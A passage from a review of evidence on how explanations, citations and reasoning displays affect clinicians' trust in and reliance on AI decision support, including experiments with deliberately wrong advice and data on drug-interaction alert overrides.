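Clinicians can also come to trust a model because it agrees with them, even without evidence that it is accurate. One Danish psychologist reported trusting the model more after agreeing with it several times, but added, "who knows if I'm wrong and this is wrong as well". Another was undecided about the first patient and soon adopted the model's suggestion. The psychologists had no data on how often the model was right, so neither they nor the researchers could tell whether this trust was justified.

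Clinicians may also overestimate how often they would read an explanation. The German clinicians surveyed tended to reject advice they couldn't understand, but ONC dropped its requirement for information about predictive tools partly because clinicians rarely opened it during care. Both can be true because opening an explanation interrupts work, whereas agreeing with a survey statement takes a few seconds. To find out whether explanations change decisions, researchers have to record what clinicians decide with and without them, and include some wrong advice.

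## Experiments with sources, rules and medical concepts as explanations

Few experiments have recorded clinicians' decisions with and without the kinds of explanation that rule-based and graph systems can display. Most of these experiments used only correct advice, so they can show whether an explanation makes clinicians follow advice more often, but not whether it helps them reject incorrect advice.

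### Explanations built on disease codes

In *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022) tested an explanation tied to a medical ontology, a structured set of medical concepts. The 28 participants were healthcare workers, including 20 nurses and five doctors. They looked at a patient's past diagnoses and estimated the chance of a heart attack in the near future, from 0 to 100%. They then saw the prediction of a neural network called Doctor AI and estimated again. Each participant did this for two similar patients, once with the prediction alone and once with the prediction and an explanation.

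The explanation came from a second program, Doctor XAI, which uses a standard list of disease codes arranged as a tree from broad to specific. It finds patients with related codes, makes artificial variations of their histories, and trains a small decision tree to imitate the neural network's predictions for them. The branch that fits the patient becomes a rule. In plain words, one such rule reads:

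> A past procedure to open a heart artery, recorded in the last two visits, AND narrowed heart arteries, recorded in the last two visits, AND no diabetic nerve damage recorded at the last visit, THEREFORE heart attack.

This explanation describes an imitation of the network, although it looks like a rule trace. The imitation is fairly close. The team's follow-up paper, *Co-design of Human-centered, Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support* (2023), reports a score of 0.90 out of 1 for agreement with the network, and 0.80 when Doctor XAI ignored the code tree. The rule also lacks a justification. Diabetes makes heart attacks more likely, so a doctor may well wonder why the absence of diabetic nerve damage counts towards predicting one.

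The team measured how far the prediction moved each participant:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

The advice counted as 100%, so someone who moved from 40% to 60% had a weight of 20 ÷ 60 = 0.33.

| | 2022 paper (28 people) | 2023 paper (41 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Median weight, prediction only | 0 | 0.12 |
| Median weight, with explanation | 0.31 | 0.33 |
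| Stated trust | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The two papers probably report one experiment at two stages. The later one repeats several participants' comments word for word, and its sample again includes one dietetic assistant and one ambulance dispatcher. The difference in weight is statistically significant in both (P = 0.002 and 0.003), but the second result shouldn't count as a replication.

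Panigutti and colleagues call the weight of advice "implicit trust". Participants' stated trust in the system's reliability, predictability and efficiency didn't change, and neither did their confidence or their intention to use the system. A simpler reading is that the explanation picked out the heart-related diagnoses from a long history, so participants may have learned something about the patient without changing their opinion of the software.

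They didn't much like the explanation either, though it still changed their estimates. Several complained of too much information or confusing disease codes, and one doctor had expected it to make the decision easier but found it made the decision harder.

The network had correctly predicted a heart attack for every patient in the experiment, so any move towards 100% was an improvement. The same explanation might move clinicians just as far towards a wrong prediction. Panigutti and colleagues acknowledge this gap and cite earlier research, including an exploratory study by Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015), as a reason to worry about over-reliance.

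### A familiar scoring rule and an unfamiliar AI

Doctors have long used the Centor score to judge whether a sore throat is strep. It adds up points for fever, pus on the tonsils, swollen neck glands, the absence of a cough and, in the modified version, age, so a screen can show the whole calculation.

Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, compared it with AI advice. Their 121 participants were US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who treat patients remotely. Each saw a short case description and a photo of the patient's throat. They diagnosed four patients with the Centor score, then four others with an AI. Chance decided which of three displays came with the AI's answer:

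- accuracy figures for the AI, next to those of a rapid strep test
- a bar chart of how much four visible signs, such as pus and redness, had contributed
- four other patients' photos, two with the same diagnosis and two with the opposite one

The AI was a mock-up, and its answers were always right.

| | Centor score | AI, accuracy figures | AI, visible signs | AI, similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
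| Strep cases identified | 10% | 62% | 60% | 62% |
| Non-strep cases identified | 75% | 77% | 65% | 90% |
| Agreement with the advice | 42% | 69% | 63% | 76% |
| Stated trust (1–7) | 4.95 | 4.65 | 4.62 | 4.82 |
| Non-strep cases sent for a test | 30% | 45% | 51% | 40% |

Clinicians were more accurate with the AI, but trust fell with two of the three displays, though the drop with similar cases could have been due to chance. Clinicians who saw either of those two displays also sent more of the patients with healthy throats for a confirmatory test. They seem to have accepted the AI's diagnosis but ordered the test in case it was wrong. Gomez and colleagues suggest that clinicians trusted the Centor score more because they knew it and professional bodies endorse it.

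The size of the accuracy gain is misleading, though. The Centor screen showed a 11–17% likelihood of strep for patients who had it and 5–10% for those who didn't. The study treated the higher range as advice to diagnose strep, so it marked clinicians wrong if they read "17%" and answered "negative", even though they had understood the number correctly. The AI's screen, by contrast, displayed "positive" or "negative". The Centor cases also always came before the AI cases and involved different patients.

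The three AI displays make a fairer comparison, because all three groups saw the same patients and the same advice. Clinicians agreed with the AI 76% of the time when they saw photos of similar cases and 63% of the time when they saw the chart of visible signs. The advice was always right, so agreement was the same as accuracy. Their trust ratings didn't differ measurably. Nobody saw the AI's answer on its own, so the photos may have made clinicians more accurate or the chart may have made them less accurate. The photos could also have made clinicians more willing to agree with any advice, which would produce the same result in an experiment without wrong advice.

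### Research papers beside the suggestion

Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Biomedical Literature to Calibrate Clinicians' Trust in AI Decision Support Systems*, used the medical literature to explain an AI's suggestions. They studied how clinicians check one another's suggestions and found that they often refer to published research. Their prototype shows the patient's history and test results, the AI's suggestion, and evidence that the language model GPT-3 has extracted from the literature. An earlier proof of concept, *Clinical Evidence Engine* (2021), explored the same approach. Qian Yang, quoted in *When do doctors trust the AI's recommendation*, argues that doctors already trust clinical trials and journal articles, so these can help them see whether the AI is likely to be right in a particular case.

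A paper can show that a treatment works in patients like the one being treated, but not why the AI suggested it. Evidence that the treatment works is often more useful to a doctor deciding whether to prescribe it. Software that searches only for papers supporting a suggestion will find some for many wrong suggestions too, so it needs to show opposing evidence just as clearly. Yang and colleagues tried out a design with clinicians but did not run a controlled comparison of decisions made with and without the papers.

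Clinicians can also view evidence without taking it in. Hussain (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, showed physicians 12 invented patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, along with results from a simulated trial and an AI's predictions. Physicians rated the predictions as more reliable after seeing information about the model's quality, but most couldn't describe the validation they had just reviewed. This complicates FDA's approach, which counts validation results as part of the basis a clinician can review.

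Two recent randomized studies tested references in cancer care. In *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), 30 urologists compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a chatbot that displays references and previews of the source text. Over ten cases, UroBot scored higher on source verifiability (84% versus 35%), and the urologists trusted it more. But its recommendations were also correct more often (73% versus 50%), so the urologists may have trusted it because of its references, its better answers or both.

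The larger study, *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026), had 356 clinicians. It broke treatment recommendations into single claims and linked each one to a guideline. The share of clinicians who expressed trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5%, an effect size of 0.94. More traditional ways of explaining a recommendation had effects of 0.25 to 0.50. This is good evidence that claim-by-claim links are persuasive, but the study reports clinicians' trust ratings, not their decisions.

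### Doctors who had to read the citations

The most informative experiment on references is *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). It measured decisions, included wrong advice and used the two reliance ratios of Schemmer and colleagues. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. They then saw the answer from CORA, a language model that searches guidelines and a textbook, and up to five passages it had cited. Before they could revise their own answer, they had to mark whether each passage supported CORA's.

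With CORA, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The published counts imply that CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time, so the physicians using it did worse than CORA alone and did not meet Schemmer and colleagues' standard for appropriate reliance.

Whether the physicians had found a supporting passage made a large difference:

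| | At least one passage judged supportive | None judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Switched from a wrong answer to CORA's right one (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept a right answer against CORA's wrong one (RSR) | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians who read the passages and found no support for a wrong answer almost always kept their own (bottom right cell). But in nearly half of the cases where the physician was right and CORA was wrong (23 of 48), the physician judged that a passage supported the wrong answer, and then usually adopted it. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can seem to support an answer without establishing it. HEG-TKG's citations often had the same weakness.

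Chanda and colleagues emphasize this danger, but physicians in their data more often erred by rejecting correct advice. They kept a wrong answer despite correct advice 61 times and gave up a correct answer for wrong advice 17 times. In more than half of those 61 cases, no passage seemed to support CORA's advice. A poor citation can therefore also do harm by discrediting a correct answer.

The table doesn't prove that citations caused these differences, because every physician saw citations with every answer and there was no comparison group without them. The physicians also judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer. Those who were unsure of their first answer may have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to switch. The groups, of 23 and 25, are also small, although the gap between 35% and 92% is too wide to be due to chance alone. Chanda and colleagues describe the finding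 as observational for these reasons.

The study also made checking unusually easy, because software highlighted the relevant sentences and nobody could skip the passages. In ordinary use, most people probably would skip them. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) recorded how chatbot users, not specifically clinicians, interacted with references. On every system, they hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time. With ChatGPT, which had the most engagement, they clicked references about 12% of the time.

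### Visible reasoning steps

Experiments on reasoning paths are smaller and harder to interpret. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians assessed AI answers to 315 cases that included medical images. The study mainly compared two versions of OpenAI's o3 model. The first could search guidelines, examine parts of an image and run clinical calculators, and it displayed those steps. The second displayed its reasoning but couldn't use tools.

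The physicians preferred the reasoning that used tools in 84% of cases, most often because it searched the literature or guidelines (119 of 265 cases). When they rejected it, their most common complaint was that it repeated itself without making progress (21 of 50), which suggests that a long reasoning path can reduce trust as well as build it.

The version with tools was also right more often, in 35% of cases compared with about 22% for the other version, so the visible steps weren't the only difference. Yan and colleagues report over-reliance on 23.9% of the wrong answers from the version with tools, meaning that physicians ranked those answers first. But the physicians had to rank three answers for every case, including one from an older model, so one had to come first even if all three were wrong. Ranking an answer first also doesn't mean that a physician would have followed it.

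The VERDICT system comes closer to a rule trace. It matches patients to clinical trials with a solver, a program that works out what follows from stated conditions, and bases its written explanation on the solver's result. In *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), one clinician compared explanations from VERDICT and two other systems without knowing which was which, and preferred VERDICT's. The comparison did not measure any effect on decisions.

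The small TxGNN test by Huang and colleagues varied the path most directly, but its baseline display showed only a confidence score, so the test didn't measure the effect of the score itself.

### Testing the path alone

No trial appears to have given clinicians the same recommendation about a patient with and without the inference path that produced it. Panigutti and colleagues came close, but the rule they showed imitated a neural network and was not itself the path to the recommendation. The evaluation of UroBot and the study of o3 changed the answers as well as the explanations.

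For the warfarin warning, such a trial would show every doctor the same alerts and randomly choose which doctors also see the path. It would need to include at least two kinds of wrong alerts. In the first, the path would expose the mistake, for example by showing that the warfarin prescription was 95 days old, although the patient stopped taking the drug last month. In the second, the path would look sound because the graph contained a false link. Doctors who see the path might catch more of the first kind and fewer of the second, and an average over both could hide the difference. Experiments on statistical predictions have already accounted for errors in both the advice and the explanation, as in *Fool Me Once?* (2024).

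An experiment also needs enough wrong advice to test whether doctors resist it. Only 48 of the 736 decisions collected by Chanda and colleagues could show whether a doctor resisted a mistake. Reliably detecting a fall in resistance from 65% to 50% would take about 170 such decisions in each group. At the same rate, the study would need more than 300 doctors answering 16 questions each. If half of the advice were wrong, about 80 doctors would be enough, but they might notice and become more suspicious than they would be of a real system.

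## Experiments with explained predictions and with wrong advice

Most controlled experiments on explanations use statistical models that estimate a risk or suggest a dose. The explanation is usually a ranking of the inputs that most influenced the result or, for a scan, a highlighted region of the image. Unlike a rule trace or a graph path, neither shows a chain of inference. But several of these experiments include wrong advice, and most tests of sources and rules do not.

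### The same advice with and without an explanation

Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, simulated a shortage of intensive-care beds. Each of 32 physicians in Vienna read the charts of the same 59 critically ill patients and estimated each patient's chance of surviving if admitted to intensive care. They then saw a computer's estimate and could revise their own. The physicians believed these estimates came from two AI systems, only one of which explained its estimates, but both showed the same predetermined figure. The system shown for each patient was chosen at random.

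The physicians typically moved about a third of the way towards the computer's estimate. The median weight of advice, which measures this shift, was 0.35 without an explanation and 0.31 with one, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.115). The physicians kept their original estimate in 30% of cases, and in the rest they typically settled halfway between that estimate and the computer's.

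Their stated trust did differ. In February 2023, at least seven months after the last session, those who remembered the systems reported a median trust of 7 out of 10 in the one with explanations and 4 in the one without. The explanations did not justify the higher trust, because they mixed real factors with fictional ones and their importance values were random numbers.

A meaningless explanation is a poor test of whether good explanations change decisions. But Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, got a similar result with a list of the inputs that mattered most to the AI's recommendation. They had 86 intensive-care doctors prescribe fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis. Depending on the case, the doctors saw no suggestion, the doses other doctors had chosen,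 the AI's doses, or the AI's doses with the explanation.

Compared with what doctors prescribed without the AI, its suggestion shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml per hour without an explanation and 85 ml per hour with one. Decisions took about as long with the explanation (83 seconds) as without it (79 seconds), so the doctors probably spent little time reading it. They rated the explanation's usefulness at about 2 out of 5, and the ratings did not predict whether they followed the explained suggestions. Because sepsis dosing has no agreed right answer, the experiment measured how much the AI influenced the doctors, not whether their doses were correct.

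*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when the software also highlighted the pixels behind the prediction. The last increase could easily be due to chance, and the surgeons had also had more time with each scan by then, because the explanation always came last.

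The apparent conflict between these results and those of Panigutti and colleagues may come from different starting points. Panigutti's participants largely ignored the bare prediction, and an explanation based on disease codes raised their median weight of advice from 0.12 to 0.33. That final figure is close to Laxar and colleagues' 0.31, but the Vienna physicians had not ignored the bare prediction. Laxar and colleagues note that people in advice experiments generally move about 30% of the way towards the advice. An explanation may bring neglected advice up to that level and add little to advice that already carries that much weight. Nagendran and colleagues suggest a similar ceiling for their own result. The experiments differed in too many other ways to confirm this.

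### When the advice is deliberately wrong

In an early experiment, *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. In a review of such research, Nagendran and colleagues report that even radiology specialists sometimes followed poor advice, although they rejected it far more often than other doctors did. They also describe an experiment in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with an AI that was wrong about a skin problem.

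The largest test of whether explanations help clinicians against wrong advice is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). The researchers recruited hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They randomly assigned 226 to see AI predictions with image-based explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone, The Hospitalist reported. Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased.

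Compared with no AI, accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher with normal predictions and explanations, and 11.3 points lower with biased predictions. Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not mitigate the harm from biased predictions. The 4.4-point gain combines the effects of the prediction and the explanation, so it isn't evidence that explaining a good prediction helps.

Later work on sepsis is more encouraging about how doctors handle bad advice. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, first checked an AI's recommendations against the records of 6,928 patients. The recommendations were better than the original doctors' decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. The team then gave 228 US critical care physicians six complex decisions. Those who saw simple recommendations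 chose the optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the AI.

Another group received less prescriptive advice, which left more of the reasoning to the doctor, and chose the optimal treatment only 42.9% of the time. Sivaraman and colleagues think a plain but weak recommendation prompted doctors to reconsider their own assessment. If so, designers can't assume that softer advice is safer.

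The two experiments don't necessarily contradict each other, because they use different yardsticks. Jabbour and colleagues compared clinicians who saw bad advice with clinicians who had no AI. Sivaraman and colleagues' 31.8% is the score of the advice itself. Doctors who would have been right 65% of the time alone could fall to 56% after seeing bad advice and still do much better than the advice. (The 65% is invented.)

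### Dermatologists who kept their own wrong answers

In Küper and colleagues' study, the more common mistake was to ignore good advice. The 223 dermatologists rated 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant". They then saw an AI's rating on the same scale and could change their own. They knew that the AI was about 80% accurate, but not that it was wrong on five particular images.

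| First answer | AI's answer | Cases | Right in the end | Reliance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 139 | RAIR 10% |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 487 | RSR 86% |

The dermatologists' accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, from 64% to 65%, although the AI alone was right 79% of the time. They kept a wrong answer despite correct advice 1,245 times and gave up a right answer for wrong advice 82 times. Accuracy fell by 7 points on cases with wrong advice and rose by 3 points on cases with correct advice. It still rose overall because correct advice was about four times as common.

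The RAIR of 10% may understate how much the dermatologists heeded the AI's advice. An answer counted as "malignant" only from 61 upwards, so a dermatologist who moved from 20 to 55 after the AI correctly called a lesion malignant still counted as wrong. More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less, but their gain in accuracy did not differ measurably from that of colleagues with five years' experience or less.

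The AI in this study gave no reasons, so the study shows how doctors treat advice without explanations. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment, who had to read cited passages, had a higher RAIR (64%) and a lower RSR (65%). The comparison can't show whether the citations caused these differences, because one group answered multiple-choice questions and the other judged photographs.

### Where doctors look when the advice is unsafe

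An explanation can help a doctor catch a mistake only if the doctor looks at it. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues followed up the prescribing experiment by recording where 19 intensive-care physicians looked (*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, 2024). The physicians wore eye-tracking glasses in a simulation suite with a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by one of the researchers. After choosing doses, they saw a safe or unsafe recommendation on a large screen with four explanations, which covered similar training examples, predicted mortality, the most important inputs, and how the AI valued different doses.

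Unsafe recommendations drew more attention than safe ones. The physicians' eyes paused on the AI screen an average of 962 times in the unsafe scenarios and 704 times in the safe ones, and nearly all the difference came from pauses on the recommendation itself. They paused on the explanations an average of 94 times in unsafe scenarios and 75 times in safe ones, but the study was too small to distinguish this difference from chance. The physicians apparently noticed that a dose was odd without needing an explanation, and it isn't clear that they then turned to the explanations to find out why.

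Afterwards, the participants rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness. Their ratings of each kind of explanation were unrelated to how often they had looked at it, which is another reason to be careful with ratings.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a related simulation study, found that physicians changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials after seeing the AI's suggestion. Physicians whose initial dose was far from the average were not measurably more likely to accept an unsafe recommendation, so a hospital couldn't easily use doctors' usual prescribing to identify those at risk of doing so.

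### AICare

In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested AICare, a richer display that doctors could explore. It plots a patient's risk over successive visits, ranks the factors behind that risk, and adds a summary written by a language model. Clicking on a factor shows its history beside the risk curve. Sixteen clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics assessed five patients with AICare and five with an ordinary summary of the record.

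With AICare, the clinicians reported less mental workload (42 instead of 47 on a 100-point scale) and more confidence in their judgments (3.7 instead of 3.3 out of 5). Zhu and colleagues compared accuracy for the eight clinicians at one hospital:

| Correct judgments | Ordinary summary | AICare |
|---|---|---|
| Five senior clinicians | 14 of 25 | 20 of 25 |
| Three junior clinicians | 11 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
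| All eight | 25 of 40 | 29 of 40 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and the juniors' apparent decline amounts to two answers. Confidence rose, but there is no clear evidence that accuracy did. Zhu and colleagues describe it as a benefit that clinicians can "decouple their confidence from the model's raw accuracy", but confidence that doesn't depend on accuracy also makes over-reliance dangerous.

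Screen recordings suggest why senior and junior clinicians might differ. Seniors inspected points on the risk curve about three and a half times as often as juniors and compared past with current data about four times as often, though only three juniors had usable recordings. The seniors' behavior resembles the "negotiation" with an AI described in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), an earlier study of 24 intensive-care clinicians.

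The AICare study can't show what explanations add to a prediction, because the comparison group received no predictions. The model was wrong on some cases, but the accuracy results don't separate those cases from the rest.

### Why an explanation might increase over-reliance

One proposed mechanism is that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, without judging the explanation's content. Nagendran and colleagues describe an experiment outside medicine in which good and poor explanations both made people follow advice more, and to the same degree. The Vienna physicians' higher trust in a system with random explanations also fits this mechanism, although they didn't follow its advice more. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (Rosenbacke, 2024) summarizes the closest clinical evidence, a study of chemotherapy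 prescribing by Naiseh and colleagues (2023). The study's 41 practitioners were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations.

Explanations don't always reassure clinicians. AICare's summary listed a digestive disease although the record gave its value as zero, and a chief physician objected that doctors can't trust a conclusion that contradicts clinical common sense. An explanation probably reassures clinicians most when they don't look at it closely or don't know enough to judge it.

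Checking explanations also takes time, and most checks find no mistake. Suppose one warning in 20 is wrong and reading an explanation takes 40 seconds, the extra time participants in the TxGNN test spent on each prediction. A doctor would spend over 13 minutes reading for each wrong warning, and might still miss it. In an earlier study by Naiseh's team, physicians and pharmacists skipped explanations that delayed their decision or seemed redundant, complex or irrelevant. Chanda and colleagues' physicians, who couldn't skip the passages, usually kept their right answer when they found no support for the AI's wrong one. Making explanations easier to check may therefore help, and *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* reports such a benefit for chest X-rays. A direct test would give doctors the same explanation in forms that take more or less effort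 to check.

The evidence on time pressure is weaker, even though FDA relies on it when treating software for urgent decisions as a device. Laxar and colleagues deliberately set a four-hour limit for the 59 patients. The physicians sped up, from a median of 198 seconds on the first patient to 152 on the last, but gave the advice no more weight as the session went on. This was a weak test of time pressure because the typical physician finished an hour early and no comparison group worked without a limit. Laxar and colleagues also cite an experiment in which sleep deprivation made people follow advice more, so tiredness may matter more than haste.

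### Whether the explanations were too poor to help

Defenders of explanations can reply that these experiments tested bad explanations. Laxar and colleagues used random values. Nagendran and colleagues concede that a list of important inputs is a limited explanation by the standards of cognitive science, and several doctors in their study thought the listed inputs made no physiological sense. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour expects that designing explanations clinicians can understand will take much discussion among experts from different disciplines.

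Some evidence supports this view. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, describe a study that varied whether the software's recommendations were correct. Clinicians who saw explanations did better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. In an experiment that Rosenbacke reviews, where the advice was correct, marks on chest X-rays made emergency and internal medicine doctors more accurate, but not radiologists.

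But supporters of the reply can use it to excuse any negative result unless they specify in advance what a good explanation is. The four kinds of explanation in the eye-tracking study did not clearly attract more attention when the advice was unsafe, and Naiseh and colleagues' four kinds did not help practitioners find mistakes. Researchers could test the reply by comparing a sound explanation with a scrambled version of it. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test, in which the researchers shuffled the factors and their contributions without telling the clinicians. The test covered only 10 cases, too few to settle the question.

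Another difficulty in improving explanations is that making them more convincing could make them less accurate. In *Evaluating Explanation Performance for Clinical Decision Support Systems for Non-imaging Data*, Roychowdhury, Lanfranchi and Mazumdar distinguish a faithful explanation, which reflects how the model works, from a plausible one, which makes sense to the reader. A statistical model may be useful because it finds patterns that doctors don't know about. Nagendran and colleagues point out that a faithful explanation of such a pattern is unlikely to persuade a doctor who judges it by familiar physiology.

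### How far the results apply to rules and graphs

Rule-based systems largely avoid that conflict, because people wrote the rules from medicine they already understood. Rule traces can also give doctors a specific fact to check against the patient, such as the date of the last warfarin prescription, whereas a list showing that age contributed 20% to a risk score does not. The lack of benefit from ranked inputs is therefore weak evidence against rule traces. It is more relevant to graph paths composed after a prediction, which can look as reasonable when the warning is wrong as a highlighted region does when the diagnosis is wrong.

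Jabbour and colleagues' finding about biased predictions probably applies to all recommenders, since the harm came from the advice and not from the kind of explanation. A rule with an outdated cut-off is similarly biased because it makes the same mistake for every patient near the cut-off. If the display shows the cut-off, a doctor who knows the current guideline could catch the error, but one who doesn't would probably follow the rule.

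The participants in these experiments volunteered and knew researchers were studying their decisions, so they probably read the explanations more carefully than doctors would at work. This caveat also applies to rule traces and graph paths.

### What the systematic reviews counted

Rosenbacke's review covers ten studies of whether explanations affect clinicians' trust. Five found that trust increased, three found no effect, and two found that it could rise or fall depending on the explanation. Complex or contradictory explanations tended to reduce trust. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias, and one involved only two physicians. The search ended in March 2023, before Laxar, Nagendran, Jabbour and their colleagues published their experiments, so the review leaves out much of the best evidence on decisions.

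Strong and colleagues reviewed 140 studies published up to October 2025, of which 57 measured trust. These studies concern working with AI in general, not only explanations. The categories overlap, because a study could use several measures and report several results:

| How the 57 studies measured trust | Studies | What they reported | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires and ratings | 41 | Higher stated trust or willingness to use AI | 28 |
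| Interviews and similar methods | 19 | A favourable change in behaviour | 11 |
| Observed behaviour | 17 | Trust in line with the AI's competence | 11 |
| Match between trust and correctness | 6 | Trust out of line with its competence, or other harm | 10 |
| | | No effect or mixed effects | 5 |

A change in what clinicians said was reported in 28 of the 41 studies that used questionnaires, and a change in what they did in 11 of the 17 that observed behaviour. Both proportions are about two thirds, so the raw counts don't show that AI changes what clinicians say more often than what they do. Strong and colleagues warn that the literature can't establish how far stated trust and behaviour diverge. Their 11 reports of well-matched trust should also be read cautiously, because only six studies measured the match directly. Some of the others reported better accuracy, which can improve even if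 clinicians just follow an AI that is usually right.

Strong and colleagues found 53 studies of explanations and displays of uncertainty. These features improved interpretability and diagnostic accuracy in 38 of the studies. The format mattered in 22, with some formats increasing mental effort or leading to over-reliance. At least seven studies reported both results. Gambetti and colleagues similarly concluded from their 31 evaluations that explanations generally raised trust and diagnostic confidence but often increased mental effort.

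Other reviews rely even more on what clinicians say. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers* (Tun, 2025) lists transparency as one of eight influences on trust, but 16 of the 27 studies it reviewed were purely qualitative. The 2026 review of medical imaging rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the strongest, 118 participants understood and trusted explanations more when the explanations showed what would have changed the prediction, but these participants weren't medical experts.

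### Why pooled results conflict

These reviews mostly count studies and do not estimate an average effect of explanations on clinicians' decisions. Strong and colleagues cite a quantitative synthesis of 52 clinical studies, but its result concerns AI assistance as a whole rather than explanations specifically. It found that clinicians with AI seldom did better than both the clinicians alone and the AI alone.

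Some of the conflict comes from counting different things as trust. One of the five positive studies in Rosenbacke's review asked 295 physicians whether explanations increased their trust. In another, 70% of pathology professionals agreed that they had. A study that found no effect used radiologists' confidence in their own answers as a stand-in for trust. Grouping these studies together mixes opinions about explanations with measured effects.

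The comparison group also matters. A study that compares explained AI with no AI, as the AICare study did, cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. Laxar and colleagues compared the same advice with and without an explanation, which is a much harder test for the explanation to pass. Expertise also changes the result, since the X-ray marks helped other doctors but not radiologists.

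Identical explanations can give opposite results if the studies include different amounts of wrong advice. A useful meta-analysis would therefore have to separate decisions made with right advice from those made with wrong advice, but many existing studies don't report them separately.

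## Drug-interaction alerts in daily use

When a prescriber orders two drugs that interact, hospital software commonly shows an alert with a severity label and a short reason, then logs what the prescriber does. Unlike the experiments, these logs cover real patients and ordinary working days. But prescribers at one site usually all see the same alert, so researchers can't tell from a log alone how the label or the reason affected prescribers' decisions, and need to compare groups who see different alerts.

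### How often clinicians override alerts

Clinicians override most interaction alerts. In *Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues reviewed 34 studies and found override rates from 55% to 98%.

Studies of drug-interaction alerts differ in setting and scope. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) covers primary care practices in Boston. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports a count of one year's alerts at a Saudi hospital. *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides* (Edrees, Amato and Wong, 2020) covers only high-priority alerts. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022)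 covers the top category of alerts at a large Belgian hospital.

| Setting | Severity of the alerts | Alerts | Overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 primary care practices, Boston, 2009–2011 | "Level 2": likely to cause serious injury | 24,849 | 60.2% |
| Hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, 2020 | Not broken down | 7,098 | 92.2% |
| US academic health center, 2016–2017 | Highest severity | 221 | 87.3% |
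| Same center | Other high-priority alerts | 15,790 | 95.8% |
| University Hospitals Leuven, Belgium, 2019–2021 | "Very severe" | 38,409 | 88.2% |

The Boston rate may be lower because a committee had spent years removing unimportant alerts from the software. The studies also counted alerts differently. The log at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan held 1,449 alerts for contraindicated drug pairs. In *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) merged repeats for the same patient, drug pair and doctor, which left 170.

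Override rates also depend on what counts as an override. *Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level* (Paterno, 2006), which studied an earlier year in the same Boston hospital group, counted an alert as accepted only if the prescriber removed one of the drugs. A doctor who kept warfarin and the antibiotic but lowered the warfarin dose and booked an INR test would still count as overriding the alert.

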